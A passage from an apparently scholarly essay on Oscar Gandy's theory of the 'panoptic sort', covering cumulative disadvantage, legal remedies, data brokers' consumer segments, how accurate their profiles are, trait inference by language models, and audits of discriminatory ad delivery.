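This example assumes that anyone who fails a gate is out for good, and that every gate adds a new disadvantage. Without these assumptions, gaps can shrink. Suppose everyone continues to the next gate, and that after the first gate, people in both groups have a 90 percent chance of passing if they passed the previous gate and a 60 percent chance if they failed it. The 10-point gap at the first gate then falls to 3 points at the second and less than 1 at the third.

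Whether disadvantage accumulates depends on how long a refusal counts against someone and whether later decision-makers add to it. In Gandy's examples, recovery is hard. He wrote that an early label of "developmentally disabled" limits a child throughout school, that segregated housing leads to segregated schools and then workplaces, and that a young man's encounters with the criminal justice system matter most. By contrast, the 1970 rule that credit bureaus must drop most unfavourable entries after seven years limits how long a missed payment can matter.

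Records can also exaggerate a difference between groups. Gandy relied here on the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, who studied racial profiling by the police. If two groups offend equally often but the police search one group twice as often, they will find about twice as many offenders there, and the arrest figures will seem to justify the extra searches.

For housing, Gandy cited 2006 government data showing that Black homebuyers were 2.7 times more likely than white ones to get a high-cost subprime loan, and 3.3 times more likely among people with high incomes. He concluded that lenders were steering Black borrowers who should have qualified for ordinary mortgages into expensive ones. That may have happened, but the comparison accounts only for income, and lenders also consider savings, debts and credit history. If those factors explain part of the gap, earlier discrimination may still have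 affected borrowers' finances and credit, so the figures are as consistent with cumulative disadvantage as with steering and don't show how much each contributed.

### Errors, bystanders and groups without a name

In his 2011 essay, Gandy attributed the accidental harm from statistical systems to errors and to side effects on other people. Errors can enter before anyone makes a prediction. An analyst may start with an unrepresentative sample, measure the wrong thing, or lose information when turning it into numbers.

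Every test can err in two ways, by finding a risk that isn't there or by missing one that is. Gandy was more interested in who suffers from these errors. A test can be accurate overall and still wrongly reject members of one group more often than another. Computer scientists later developed formal measures of fairness to describe this problem. Gandy added in the 2007 lecture that society tolerates errors more readily when they harm people it values less.

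Other harm would remain even if the predictions were perfect. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction, such as that caused by factory smoke, an externality. When a lender buys a score from a credit bureau, both gain. Neither pays for the harm if a refusal forces someone into a worse loan or a neighbourhood loses the shop that the loan would have financed. Gandy argued that firms have little reason to notice such effects, let alone who bears them.

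Coate and Loury's model contains an externality of the same kind. Each employer who rejects unclear results makes training slightly less worthwhile for everyone in the group, including people who never apply to that employer. Every employer's choice is rational, but employers and workers would both be better off if the whole group faced the lower standard. This gives Gandy an economic argument for intervention that doesn't depend on a view of equality.

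Gandy also returned to the groups that analysts construct, whose members rarely know they belong. He borrowed three kinds of identification from the scholar David Phillips: attaching a name to someone, being able to locate or reach them, and assigning attributes to them. A company can harm people through the attributes it assigns to their group, even if it never learns their names.

### Why consent and lawsuits don't solve the problem

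In Gandy's view, people can't give informed consent because nobody can foresee how a piece of information will affect their opportunities years later. They also can't easily refuse, since any use of the internet produces transaction-generated information. He called it disingenuous to suggest that users had agreed to this.

Data protection law included a principle limiting what organisations may do with data after collecting it. Gandy considered this principle the most important and the one companies ignored most. The Federal Trade Commission had reduced the full set of principles to "notice and choice", in which companies describe their practices and customers either accept them or go elsewhere. The limit is also hard to enforce against data mining, which always puts data to a further use, because a customer would struggle to prove in court that the new use was incompatible with the original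 one. Removing names offers little protection because analysts can often identify people again.

FIDIS, a European research network on identity, agreed that data protection was failing to deal with profiling, but it put more faith in transparency. It proposed building tools into computer systems to show people when a machine had made a decision about them and why, because nobody can challenge a decision they don't know about. These tools would have helped Hazem Salem, Kroger's "non-loyal" customer, but they would have done less for the person with a signal of 700, who could learn exactly how the firm reached 650 and still have no error to correct.

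Tort law, which lets people sue for compensation, looked more promising to Gandy because it deals with harm directly, but he found obstacles at almost every step. A product liability claim requires a product, a defect and an injury. Courts may not regard a score as a product, people have come to accept faulty software, and American rating agencies had successfully defended their ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment. A court would also have to divide the blame among the software developer, the supplier of the data and the company that made the decision. Each victim's loss may be too small to interest a lawyer, even when the total is large.

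Because intent is almost impossible to prove, Gandy suggested strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Companies can foresee this harm without knowing who will suffer it. His example was a test whose maker claimed it could predict a baby's sex with 99.9 percent accuracy and was sued by 100 families. Even if the claim were true, 100,000 tests would produce about 100 wrong answers. But strict liability requires a court to work out what each person has lost, which may be impossible after a lifetime of small refusals. Gandy concluded that lawsuits would place too heavy a burden on society, and turned to regulation.

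### Scoring as a hazardous product

Under American law, products are inherently dangerous if their danger "cannot be eliminated without impairing their intended function", in the wording Gandy quotes. He thought the statistical tools behind profiling fitted this description because they exist to separate winners from losers, so somebody will always lose. The law doesn't usually ban such products, but it can require makers to test them and pay for the damage. He noted that the Food and Drug Administration required much more testing than the agency responsible for ordinary consumer goods.

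Gandy also used pollution as a model. A factory that has to pay for its smoke has a reason to produce less of it, and he wanted developers and users of profiling systems to bear the full social cost of their decisions. He described two ways to do this. Regulators who understand the technology well enough could tell companies how to reduce the harm, or they could use performance-based regulation, in which companies choose their own methods and pay penalties based on the measured results. He also suggested charging developers first and letting them pass the cost on to customers, as a carbon tax might apply at mines and oil wells.

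The comparison with carbon has a weakness, though, because a tonne of coal does the same damage whoever burns it, while the same statistical tool can exclude people or help them. Gandy wanted schools to use tests to find resilient students from disadvantaged backgrounds and offer them harder courses. A tax on developers would fall on this use as well. Performance-based penalties suit his purpose better because they depend on how the tools affect people.

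They also have practical problems. A regulator would need to know the race and income of the people a company accepts and refuses, which brings back the conflict with privacy. It would also have to separate one lender's effect on its applicants from everything else that had happened to them. Gandy admitted that putting a price on the harm is still difficult under regulation. But a regulator doesn't have to do so for each victim, since it can set a target for a whole group and adjust the penalty until companies meet it.

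Gandy expected industries to resist politically, by asking for exemptions and perhaps by coming to dominate their regulators. He thought campaigners would get little sympathy by talking about the usual victims. Congress had recently restricted the use of genetic information in health insurance and employment, and he believed the law passed because anyone might carry a bad gene. That seems a sound lesson about tactics, but it doesn't fit consumer scoring very well, because someone with a high income and a long credit history can reasonably expect to benefit from being scored.

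### When is it wrong to generalise?

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalisation in *Profiles, Probabilities and Stereotypes* (2003), which influenced Gandy even though he resisted its conclusions. In Gandy's summary, Schauer argues that a group's average is evidence about its members, and that it is rational to use this evidence over many decisions, even if the groups differ only slightly and most members don't have the trait in question.

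The usual complaint against this is personal. *Differences that make a difference* gives the example of an ambitious young woman whose employer hesitates to promote her because women her age are more likely to leave for family reasons. She has never considered leaving and objects, "Don't judge me by my group!"

She has a point, but generalising can't always be wrong. If the employer looks at her degree and her last job instead, it is still relying on how people with similar records have performed. Her complaint is better understood as being about γ, that the employer has given her own record too little weight or hasn't asked about her plans. Phelps's defence of the traveller who avoids the hotel also depended on information being expensive, so an employer who could cheaply find out more, and doesn't, can't use it.

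Schauer himself wanted to limit the use of some categories. Race and sex are easy to see, so people tend to rely on them too much, mostly to exclude. If every employer, landlord and shopkeeper makes the same small inference, the same people lose each time. This is close to Gandy's argument about cumulative disadvantage and is a reason to forbid a generalisation even when it is accurate.

Philosophers have offered other explanations of when discrimination is wrong. Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that it is wrong when it demeans people, which depends on what the act means in a particular society, not on what the decision-maker intends. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) that it is wrong because of the harm it does, and he gives particular weight to people who are already badly off. Benjamin Eidelson argues that it is wrong when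 it is disrespectful, meaning that it fails to treat others as moral equals and as individuals who make their own choices.

*Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect* (Sahlgren, 2020) applied a modified version of Eidelson's theory to decisions by computer. On this account, a system can be wrong because it causes material harm, sends a demeaning message or reinforces stigma. It may therefore not be wrong for a system to disadvantage people who share only an odd combination of traits, since nobody looks down on them for it. Sahlgren also accepts that discrimination by algorithm might, in some limited cases, be morally neutral if it stays secret.

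Gandy would reject both conclusions. His work on analysts' segments was about groups that have no social identity, and he thought secrecy made their position worse. Lippert-Rasmussen's focus on harm fits Gandy's view better than Hellman's focus on demeaning treatment. A bank that quietly refuses Tavani's executive because of a pattern in its data may do serious harm without demeaning anyone. But the executive is hardly among the worst off, so even Lippert-Rasmussen's approach gives him a weaker complaint than a poor family would have.

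Some of Gandy's arguments, such as those about errors, harm to third parties and uninformed consent, apply however the groups came to differ. He also objected to "actuarial fairness", the insurers' principle that each customer should pay according to risk. He thought it punished people for bad luck, such as being born poor. That objection would also apply to charging young drivers more for car insurance, since they can't help their age. Most people accept that practice, partly because everyone is young at some point.

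Gandy needs the premise about past injustice to argue that acting on an accurate prediction is unjust to a group. If one group averages 600 and the other 650 because members of the first group chose to save less, a firm that refuses an applicant from the first group is hard on someone who may be an exception, but it doesn't add to an injustice against the group. If the gap exists because federal officials kept the applicant's grandparents from buying a house, the refusal passes on a loss that the family should never have suffered.

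The evidence for this premise is strong for home ownership, given how the Federal Housing Administration treated Black borrowers, and reasonable for differences in credit scores that follow from wealth. No one has produced similar evidence for people who buy their groceries at two supermarkets.

Even where the premise holds, a lender can reply that it didn't cause the injustice and that the government should pay to correct it. Gandy's answer has to come from his argument about externalities. The lender didn't create the difference between 600 and 650, but if its refusals help to keep the first group at 600, it is responsible for that effect.

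## Data brokers, hidden scores and inferred traits, 2010 to 2026

Many companies now sort people with help from data brokers, which collect and sell data about people they have no direct dealings with. The trade is old, as the credit bureaus and Acxiom's 1999 catalogue show, but after 2010 smartphones and web tracking gave brokers much more to collect. Even then, few of the people in the brokers' files had heard of them.

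Two federal inquiries soon examined the business. The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff questioned nine companies for *A Review of the Data Broker Industry* (2013). Acxiom, Experian and Epsilon, three of the largest, refused to name their customers or their specific sources. For *Data Brokers* (2014), the FTC used legal orders to get information from nine companies, three of which had also been in the Senate inquiry.

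### How a broker builds and sells a profile

Brokers start with public records, such as property deeds and court judgments, and add purchase histories from shops and answers from surveys and warranty cards. Epsilon posted a survey to about 36 million households every January. About 5.2 million returned it, answering questions about conditions such as depression and high blood pressure in exchange for coupons and a chance to win $10,000. Equifax gave the Senate Commerce Committee a list of roughly 75,000 data elements it used to build marketing products. One of them was the number of whiskey drinks a person had consumed in the past 30 days.

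Brokers also buy from one another. Seven of the nine companies in the FTC study exchanged data, so a person who found a mistake would struggle to trace its source.

Companies then work out which records belong to the same person. An email address is a good link because people use the same one in many places. Two companies can match their customer lists without showing each other the addresses if they run each address through the same mathematical function, which is called hashing. The same address always produces the same code, so the companies can compare codes instead. If the records have no address in common, a company can guess. A phone and a laptop that use the same home internet connection every evening probably belong to one household, though not necessarily to one person.

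Brokers use similar links to connect shop purchases with web browsers. When someone logs in to a website that works with a broker, the broker can recognise the email address and place a cookie on the browser. Advertisers can then choose that person's online ads based on what they bought in shops. Companies often call such data anonymous because they replace the name with a code. The Senate Commerce Committee quotes Turow's objection that the claim means little if a company can still follow people and interact with them.

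Brokers fill gaps in a profile by inference. Some inferences follow simple rules, such as assuming that anyone with a boating licence is interested in boating. Others come from a model. In the FTC's example, a broker takes everyone who bought camping gear last year, identifies other characteristics they share, and looks for people with those characteristics who haven't bought any. The broker then puts those people in a segment called "Consumers Interested in Buying Camping Gear". The same method can predict who is likely to dispute a credit card charge.

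A broker can sell the result as a list of names or add it to a client's own customer file. It can also make the segment available in the automatic auctions for advertising space on websites. The Markup's *From “Heavy Purchasers” of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023) gives a simplified example of an auction, in which a woman opens a news article about depression because a close friend suffers from it. As the page loads, an advertising platform sends out a notice with details of the page, her device's advertising ID, her internet address and often her rough location. One bidder looks up the ID and finds her in a segment called "Health & Fitness::Depression". It bids on behalf of an antidepressant maker, wins, and shows her the company's ad, all within milliseconds.

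She isn't depressed, and she may be in the segment because of articles like this one. The mistake hardly matters to the drug company, which has lost a fraction of a cent.

### Lists of people short of money

One broker in the FTC study had 3,000 segments for nearly every American consumer. Many were harmless, such as "Dog Owner". Others combined income with age, family or ethnicity.

| Segment | Who is in it | Reported by |
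|---|---|---|
| American Royalty | Wealthy couples and families in prestigious suburbs | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Married Sophisticates | Upper-middle-class couples in their thirties without children | FTC |
| Urban Scramble | People on low incomes, many of them Latino or African American | FTC |
| Rural Everlasting | Single people over 66 with little education or wealth | FTC |
| Hard Times | Older, poor, ethnically diverse single people in inner-city flats | Senate Commerce Committee |

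Experian described "Hard Times" as "the bottom of the socioeconomic ladder". A company could use such a list to avoid these people or to seek them out. Experian suggested both uses for ChoiceScore, a product that identified people who made little use of banks, including widows, recent legal immigrants and soldiers. Clients could use it to advertise prepaid cards and other "non-traditional" financial products, and to exclude from mailings people who were unlikely to get approval. Gandy had predicted both kinds of treatment in 1993.

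Some lists reached people who meant harm. InfoUSA, a broker outside the Senate inquiry, advertised "Oldies but Goodies", a list of gullible people who wanted to believe their luck could change. It sold the contact details of a 92-year-old army veteran to a scam artist, and telemarketing criminals raided the veteran's bank account. In 2011 another company, Teletrack, paid $1.8 million to settle federal charges that it had sold lists of people who had applied for payday loans and similar credit.

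The Senate Commerce Committee's staff did not check whether anyone had misused the nine companies' lists, so their report shows what was for sale but not how often the lists harmed people. Federal Trade Commission member Julie Brill was still asking in an AdExchanger interview, "How is 'ethnic second city struggler' being used?"

The industry said there was little to worry about. Tony Hadley of Experian told the committee that marketing data brought significant benefits to consumers, the economy and society (Hadley (2013), in *Experian Testimony*). A spokeswoman for the Direct Marketing Association told The Spokesman-Review that the worst that could happen was a wrong prediction and an offer that didn't interest the customer. That is a fair description of what happens to the woman who sees an ad for antidepressants, but it overlooks people who get no offer because a client has removed them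 from a mailing. It also overlooks the veteran, who suffered because a thief correctly picked out a likely victim.

### Scores outside the credit laws

The World Privacy Forum, a research group in San Diego, surveyed consumer scores in *The Scoring of America* (Dixon and Gellman, 2014). The report defined a consumer score as any number that describes or predicts a person's habits, and listed scores for profitability, health risk, fraud and much else. Dixon and Gellman compared these scores to credit scores in the 1950s, which were at the same early stage and which lenders kept largely secret from consumers until 2000. A company could base a consumer score on thousands of factors, including race or health, without telling the person that the score existed.

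The Fair Credit Reporting Act generally does not cover scores that companies use for marketing, but marketing is hard to separate from lending in practice. American Banker reported the concern that Experian's profitability scores could become "unregulated proxies for credit risk". The law generally bars marketers from using an individual's FICO score, the best-known American credit score, so Equifax sold them averages. Many of its marketing products gave the same figure to every household with the same nine-digit ZIP code, which may cover only one side of a street. This applies PRIZM's method to much smaller areas, and it has the same fault of judging households by their neighbors.

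The cable company Cable One provides a rare example of how a firm used such a score. In *Panoptic Missorts and the Hegemony of U.S. Data Privacy Policy*, Blevins (2016) reports that the company used low FICO scores to identify "hollow value" customers, whom it expected to dispute bills, pay irregularly and buy fewer expensive services. Its staff spent less time on these customers, even those who had always paid Cable One promptly.

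Errors do more damage in scores that check identity. Pam Dixon, the Forum's director, said in *Little-known scores rank consumers' value* (2014) that people who had just married or had suffered identity theft would get very low identity scores and might struggle to open a bank account or buy a phone. She gave no figures. For newlyweds, the low score is presumably because a new surname doesn't match older records. People who are turned away may not learn that a broker was involved, and the FTC found that only one of the four brokers selling identity and fraud checks let people correct their data.

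Dixon and Gellman accepted that scoring could be useful. They wanted companies to publish the name, purpose, scale and factors of every score, but suggested that the weights could stay secret. Publishing this information would help people find false entries and let outsiders look for proxies, though without the weights outsiders could not tell how much a postcode or surname counted.

### The Xandr file and the industry since

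The privacy researcher Wolfie Christl later found a spreadsheet on the website of Xandr, an advertising platform that Microsoft had bought from AT&T. He gave it to journalists in the United States and Germany, as Cracked Labs' *The Xandr File* explains. The spreadsheet dated from May 2021 and listed 650,000 segments from 93 suppliers. Companies owned by Oracle had supplied 36 percent of the segments.

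The segments included "heavy purchasers" of pregnancy tests, people prone to depression, people who had visited mosques, and people who felt they got "a raw deal out of life". Some covered visitors to particular buildings, including the Federal Trade Commission. One list of adults to target with an ADHD drug included the instruction "NO COLORADO", apparently because of that state's privacy law.

The total makes the classification of people look finer than it was. Several suppliers sold versions of the same category, and some rows were made for a single campaign or a small local business. Other rows did not describe readers, but listed words that helped advertisers keep their ads away from articles on subjects such as terrorism. Even so, the file had far more categories than PRIZM, which began with 40 types. Microsoft removed the file after The Markup asked about it.

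Oracle closed its advertising business in 2024, and two advertising groups now own the best-known brokers. Publicis bought Epsilon in 2019, and Omnicom acquired Acxiom's parent company in 2025. Sensitive lists stayed on sale. In February 2025, WIRED reported on segments that advertisers could reach through Google's ad-buying platform. One linked more than 140 million mobile IDs to opioid use, according to a passage quoted by Mind Matters, and another contained people "likely to have an Endocrine disorder". Google replied that its policies did not permit the use of such segments. Candid.Technology notes that advertisers had uploaded the lists and that Google had not created them. An opioid list that long must rest on very loose criteria, so it is probably a poor guide to who takes opioids.

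Large advertisers now put more effort into matching their customer records with other companies' audiences. Google (2026) offers a system that connects an advertiser's customer list with viewing data from streaming services such as Roku, inside a sealed part of a computer, and tracks customers from a television ad to a purchase. The supermarket group Albertsons uses a related Google system called PAIR, which already works with more than 20,000 publishers' web domains. Google was also extending its audience segments to 96 percent of households with ad-supported internet television, and its late-2025 reporting tools listed "lookalike" and "commerce" among ten kinds of audience.

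These systems address part of the privacy complaint, because an advertiser and a television company can match their customers without handing over their lists, but they don't change how people are sorted. The gain from that sorting may also be modest. In an example that Google chose to publicise, PAIR reduced Hyundai's cost of reaching each person by 8 percent compared with other segments.

### How often the profiles are wrong

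Paul Bowers, a reader of The Markup, asked the grocery chain Food Lion for his file and found that it had put his household in the "Tough Times" segment. Experian describes this segment much as it describes "Hard Times", with "lower income" in place of "down-scale". Bowers said he and his wife did pretty well and that the income figures were "way off". He suspected that Food Lion had judged him by the area around its shop.

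*How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (2019), by Nico Neumann, Catherine Tucker and Timothy Whitfield, tested whether such mistakes were common. Its three field tests covered more than 90 ready-made audiences from 19 brokers and compared the brokers' labels with what people had said about themselves. In one test, only about 42 percent of the people labelled as men were men. Buying an audience raised the share of people with the desired trait by 0 to 77 percent compared with choosing people at random, depending on the trait. Using the audiences together with software that adjusted the campaign as it ran raised the share by an average of 123 percent.

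They concluded that segments were often a poor buy unless the advertising space was expensive. Suppose an advertiser wants to reach a group that makes up 25 percent of the public. Using a segment raises the group's share of the ad's audience to 40 percent, but costs $1.50 per thousand ads.

| Price of space per thousand ads | Cost per thousand of the right people, without the segment | With the segment |
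|---|---|---|
| $2 | $8.00 | $8.75 |
| $10 | $40.00 | $28.75 |

Giridhari Venkatadri, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues found similar problems with older kinds of broker data in *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2019). At the time, advertisers on Facebook could target people by traits that brokers such as Acxiom and Experian had supplied. Brokers had linked data to more than 90 percent of American Facebook accounts. The researchers aimed ads at individual traits and tracked which of 183 American volunteers received them, to learn which traits brokers had assigned to each person. The volunteers said that at least 40 percent of these traits were not at all accurate.

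A segment can be useful to an advertiser even if most of its members don't belong there. Suppose 100 people in 10,000 have a certain illness, and a model correctly picks out 80 of them but also picks out 5 percent of everyone else. The segment then has 575 members, of whom 495 are healthy. Only 14 percent have the illness, but that is 14 times the rate in the population, and a drug company might pay for it. Brokers therefore have little commercial reason to remove the 495 healthy people, who may be listed as sick.

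*Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (2024), by Neumann, Tucker and three other researchers, combined five field tests with data from 15 brokers. It found that people with higher incomes or homes in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and that their profiles were more likely to be accurate. The researchers linked this to the larger amount of data brokers can collect on people who spend more time online and own more devices. Differences between brokers explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, so a client couldn't have solved the problem by choosing a different broker.

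### Whether errors weaken the critique

Blevins calls these mistakes "missorts" and argues that they are a separate harm from the one Gandy described. He says the panoptic sort produces efficiency, while the missort produces inefficiency and misrepresents people. His main examples are two people who went to court. In one case, Bank of America told credit bureaus that Nahid Noori was dead. She said the bank kept doing so after she reported the error, and that lenders then refused her a mortgage and other credit. She lost, partly because she could not document the refusals and partly because the court accepted that the bank's procedures were reasonable.

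Thomas Robins was single, childless and out of work when he discovered that the people-search site Spokeo listed him as a wealthy, married professional with children. Most marketers would value that profile more highly than an accurate one, but Robins argued that it would make employers think him overqualified and unwilling to move. In 2016 the US Supreme Court sent his case back to a lower court to decide whether he had suffered a concrete injury, and the lower court later held that he had.

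Another case shows the limits of suing over a misclassification. The credit bureau TransUnion compared only consumers' names, not their dates of birth, with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer saw the resulting alert on Sergio Ramirez's report and refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. In 2021 the Supreme Court allowed damages claims only for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to another company, although the others had the same false entry in their files.

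Errors weaken one part of Gandy's critique. He described the sort as a powerful system of control, but a company that can't reliably tell men from women has less control than it advertises. Errors can also protect people. A poor pensioner with no profile will not appear on a list of gullible pensioners, and one mistakenly classed as wealthy could receive the offers meant for "American Royalty".

But errors weaken the defence of profiling more than the critique. Phelps's employer could justify judging people by their group because the judgement was right on average, but a company that buys a "male" segment made up mostly of women can't. The results of *Data Deserts* also fit Aigner and Cain's model. If data on poorer people is less reliable, a sensible firm will give their individual records less weight, so a poor household that manages its money well has trouble showing it. The study measured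 marketing profiles, so it doesn't prove that this happens in lending, where companies use better records and have more to lose from a mistake.

Blevins wants people to be able to correct their records, and suggests suing for "false light", an American privacy claim for misleading portrayals. This would have helped Noori and Robins. Gandy's complaint is about people it would not help, such as Hazem Salem, whose "non-loyal" label was right. Treating accuracy as the goal also carries a risk, because brokers would have to collect more about poor people to profile them as accurately as rich ones.

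### What language models infer from ordinary writing

Brokers need records such as purchases and addresses, but a language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, can infer traits from what someone writes. By learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, it picks up which expressions go with which places, ages and jobs. *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Robin Staab, Mark Vero and colleagues, gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. That person probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions turn right from the left-hand lane.

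Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles and asked language models to guess traits such as age, sex, income, education and location from the comments. OpenAI's GPT-4 got about 85 percent right on its first guess and about 95 percent within three guesses. It did worst on income. The researchers estimated that the models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers. The answers used for scoring came from human readers who had studied the comments and searched the web, and the commenters had not confirmed them. The scores therefore measure how often the models agreed with careful readers about people who had left clues, and accuracy would be lower for the average user.

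Models have since become much better at identifying people as well as classifying them. Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues reported in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) that their systems could match accounts under false names to their owners or to the owners' other accounts. In one test, the systems found up to 68 percent of the true matches with 90 percent of their answers correct, while the best older method found almost none. False names had long protected people mainly because unmasking them took an investigator hours, and these systems remove much of that protection.

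A chat assistant may also classify its own user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and colleagues read an open chat model's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class from its internal workings. When they changed those estimates, the model's answers changed too. Nobody had built consumer segments into the model or told it to rank anyone. Adapting answers to the user may also be helpful, as when a child asks about a disease.

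Advertising gives companies a reason to use what people tell an assistant. In December 2025 Meta began using conversations with its assistant to choose ads and other content on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. It said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation and some other subjects to choose ads. In February 2026 OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It chose ads by the topic of the conversation and, unless users switched personalisation off, by their past chats and their responses to earlier ads. Advertisers got overall figures for views and clicks but did not see the chats. OpenAI also promised to keep ads away from sensitive subjects and from users it predicted were under 18.

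Even if a subject is excluded, a model could still infer facts about it from other chats. A man might ask for a week of dinners under $30 and then for help with a letter to his landlord, without mentioning his income. If a company used these chats to estimate his income, he could see ads for costly loans without any advertiser learning his name. Neither company has said that it does this, and outside researchers can't easily check because each user sees only their own ads.

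### Ranking or control

The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy developed a theory of ranking close to Gandy's. Max Weber had used "class situation" to mean the chances in life that people get from what they can sell in a market, such as property or skills. In *Classification Situations* (2013), Fourcade and Healy argued that scoring had added another source of advantage. Two people with the same job and income can face very different prices for a loan because a lender has put them in different categories. Those categories then affect whether they can buy a house or how much they pay for insurance.

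Fourcade and Healy, like Gandy, think that such categories can shape people's lives even if the members never recognise one another as a group. They put more weight than he does on how the poor enter the market. American lenders had once refused risky borrowers, but scoring let them lend to the same people at higher rates. The woman with no ordinary credit card is now a profitable customer. Gandy anticipated this trade with his "scavengers", but he described them as businesses that dealt in what respectable companies had thrown away, whereas by the 2000s large banks were also in the trade.

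Fourcade and Healy's later book, *The Ordinal Society* (2024), explains why people put up with being ranked. Scores seem to reward what each person has done, such as paying bills or driving carefully, so a low rank looks deserved. People also hand over much of the data willingly, in exchange for services they enjoy. Gandy stressed how sorting carries old inequalities of race and class forward. Fourcade and Healy agree, but focus more on how it creates a new order that even its losers may regard as fair.

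Their account fits Salem, who does shop elsewhere, better than it fits much of what brokers sell. Bowers apparently ended up in "Tough Times" because of where he bought food, and households that share an Equifax average get the same figure however they behave. Gandy's older picture of people judged by their neighbourhood and ethnicity describes these products better.

Shoshana Zuboff, who had earlier studied the pulp mill, moved further from Gandy's account. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she argued that Google discovered around 2001 that it could use data left over from its searches, which she calls "behavioural surplus", to predict which ads people would click. In her account, companies then sell predictions of what people will do, and the surest way to improve a prediction is to influence the behaviour. One of her examples is the game Pokémon Go, which led players to shops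 and restaurants that had paid for visitors.

Zuboff and Gandy both describe companies that turn everyday life into predictions for sale, but they disagree about the main harm. Zuboff thinks it is the loss of autonomy, which threatens everyone, including the rich. Gandy was concerned with what companies give to some people and withhold from others. A company could cause either harm without the other, by sorting people without changing their minds or by manipulating all its customers equally.

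The evidence for large-scale control is weaker than Zuboff's language suggests. She discusses a 2010 experiment in which Facebook showed about 60 million Americans a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted. People who saw this reminder were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw none. That is a lot of votes across a whole country, but very few people changed what they did. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues tested ads for beauty products matched to women's personalities. Matching raised purchases by as much as 50 percent, but the campaign reached about 3.1 million people and sold only 390 products. Critics added that Facebook's software had chosen who saw each ad, so the groups might have differed from the start.

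Ranking people also requires much less accuracy than controlling them. A lender or shop can profit from a segment that is right slightly more often than chance, because it makes the decision itself and can average its mistakes over many customers. To control someone, a company has to know what will influence that person, who then has to respond. Since brokers often get sex and income wrong, Gandy's theory is a better guide to what most of them can do with their data. Chat assistants could change this, because they can learn from each reply and try again.

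Car insurance shows that monitoring can both sort people and change their behavior. *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, studied an American insurer that offered discounts to drivers who let a device record their driving. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, which improved the insurer's ranking of its customers. Drivers also became about 30 percent safer while the device was recording, which meant fewer accidents. They knew about the device, understood roughly what it measured and stood to save money, so the program was much closer to Bentham's inspection lodge than a secret consumer segment is.

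## Tests for discrimination in advertising, lending and insurance, 2013 to 2026

Hazem Salem could read his own Kroger file but couldn't see what Kroger offered anyone else. Researchers who suspect discrimination have the same problem with any company that keeps its formulas and customer records secret. Some have posed as many different customers and compared the results. Others have bought advertisements and checked who received them, or analysed the mortgage records that American lenders must report to the government.

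These methods can show that a system treats groups differently, and sometimes what triggers the difference. They are worse at showing who is responsible or whether the difference is legally justified.

### Searching for names

When Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, searched for her own name, Google showed her an ad headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The ad came from Instant Checkmate, which sells public records and had no arrest record for her in its database. Searches for three women called Jill produced neutral ads from the same company, although it had arrest records under all three names.

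In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether this was a pattern by searching for the full names of 2,184 real people on Google and on the Reuters news site, where Google supplied the ads. She used first names, mainly from earlier studies of birth records, that parents of one race had chosen far more often than parents of the other.

| Site | First names | Instant Checkmate ads | Share suggesting an arrest |
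|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Mostly Black | 488 | 60% |
| Reuters | Mostly white | 638 | 48% |
| Google | Mostly Black | 366 | 92% |
| Google | Mostly white | 66 | 80% |

Neither gap is likely to be due to chance. There were exceptions, such as Dustin, a name given mostly to white babies, which brought up an arrest ad on Reuters 81 percent of the time.

Sweeney could not tell who had caused the difference. An advertiser could give Google several versions of an ad. Google showed them equally often at first, then favoured whichever got the most clicks. Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it had supplied the same wording for groups of surnames, whatever the first name. If that was true, users may have caused the difference by clicking on "Arrested?" more often when a name sounded Black.

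Sweeney also didn't measure whether the ads harmed people, for example by leading an employer who saw one beside an applicant's name to think less of the applicant.

### Simulated job seekers

First names can suggest a person's age and class as well as race. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, avoided this problem by simulating 1,000 web users who differed only in gender. Their program randomly set half of them to male and half to female on Google's ad settings page. All of them visited 100 websites about employment and then collected the ads that Google placed on the Times of India site.

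Ads for a coaching service that promised jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times to profiles set to male and 318 times to profiles set to female. Because the program had assigned the settings at random, the gender setting almost certainly caused the difference.

When the researchers repeated the experiment two months later, the result was no longer statistically significant. The same ads appeared only 48 times, all to "men", which was too few to establish a difference. Three other experiments with the gender setting also found no significant difference. Advertisers change their campaigns all the time, so an outside test shows only how a system behaved on the days when the researchers ran it.

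Datta and colleagues could not assign blame either. The coaching service may have asked Google for a male audience, Google's software may have predicted that men would click, or other advertisers may have outbid the service to reach women. Researchers can rule out the first explanation by buying the ads themselves.

### How an auction skews an audience

For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads. In most of their experiments, they gave several ads the same audience, budget and running time, and varied only the content. They never asked Facebook to favour men or women, or Black or white users.

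Facebook auctions each chance to show a user an ad, much as other websites do, but the highest bid doesn't always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad.

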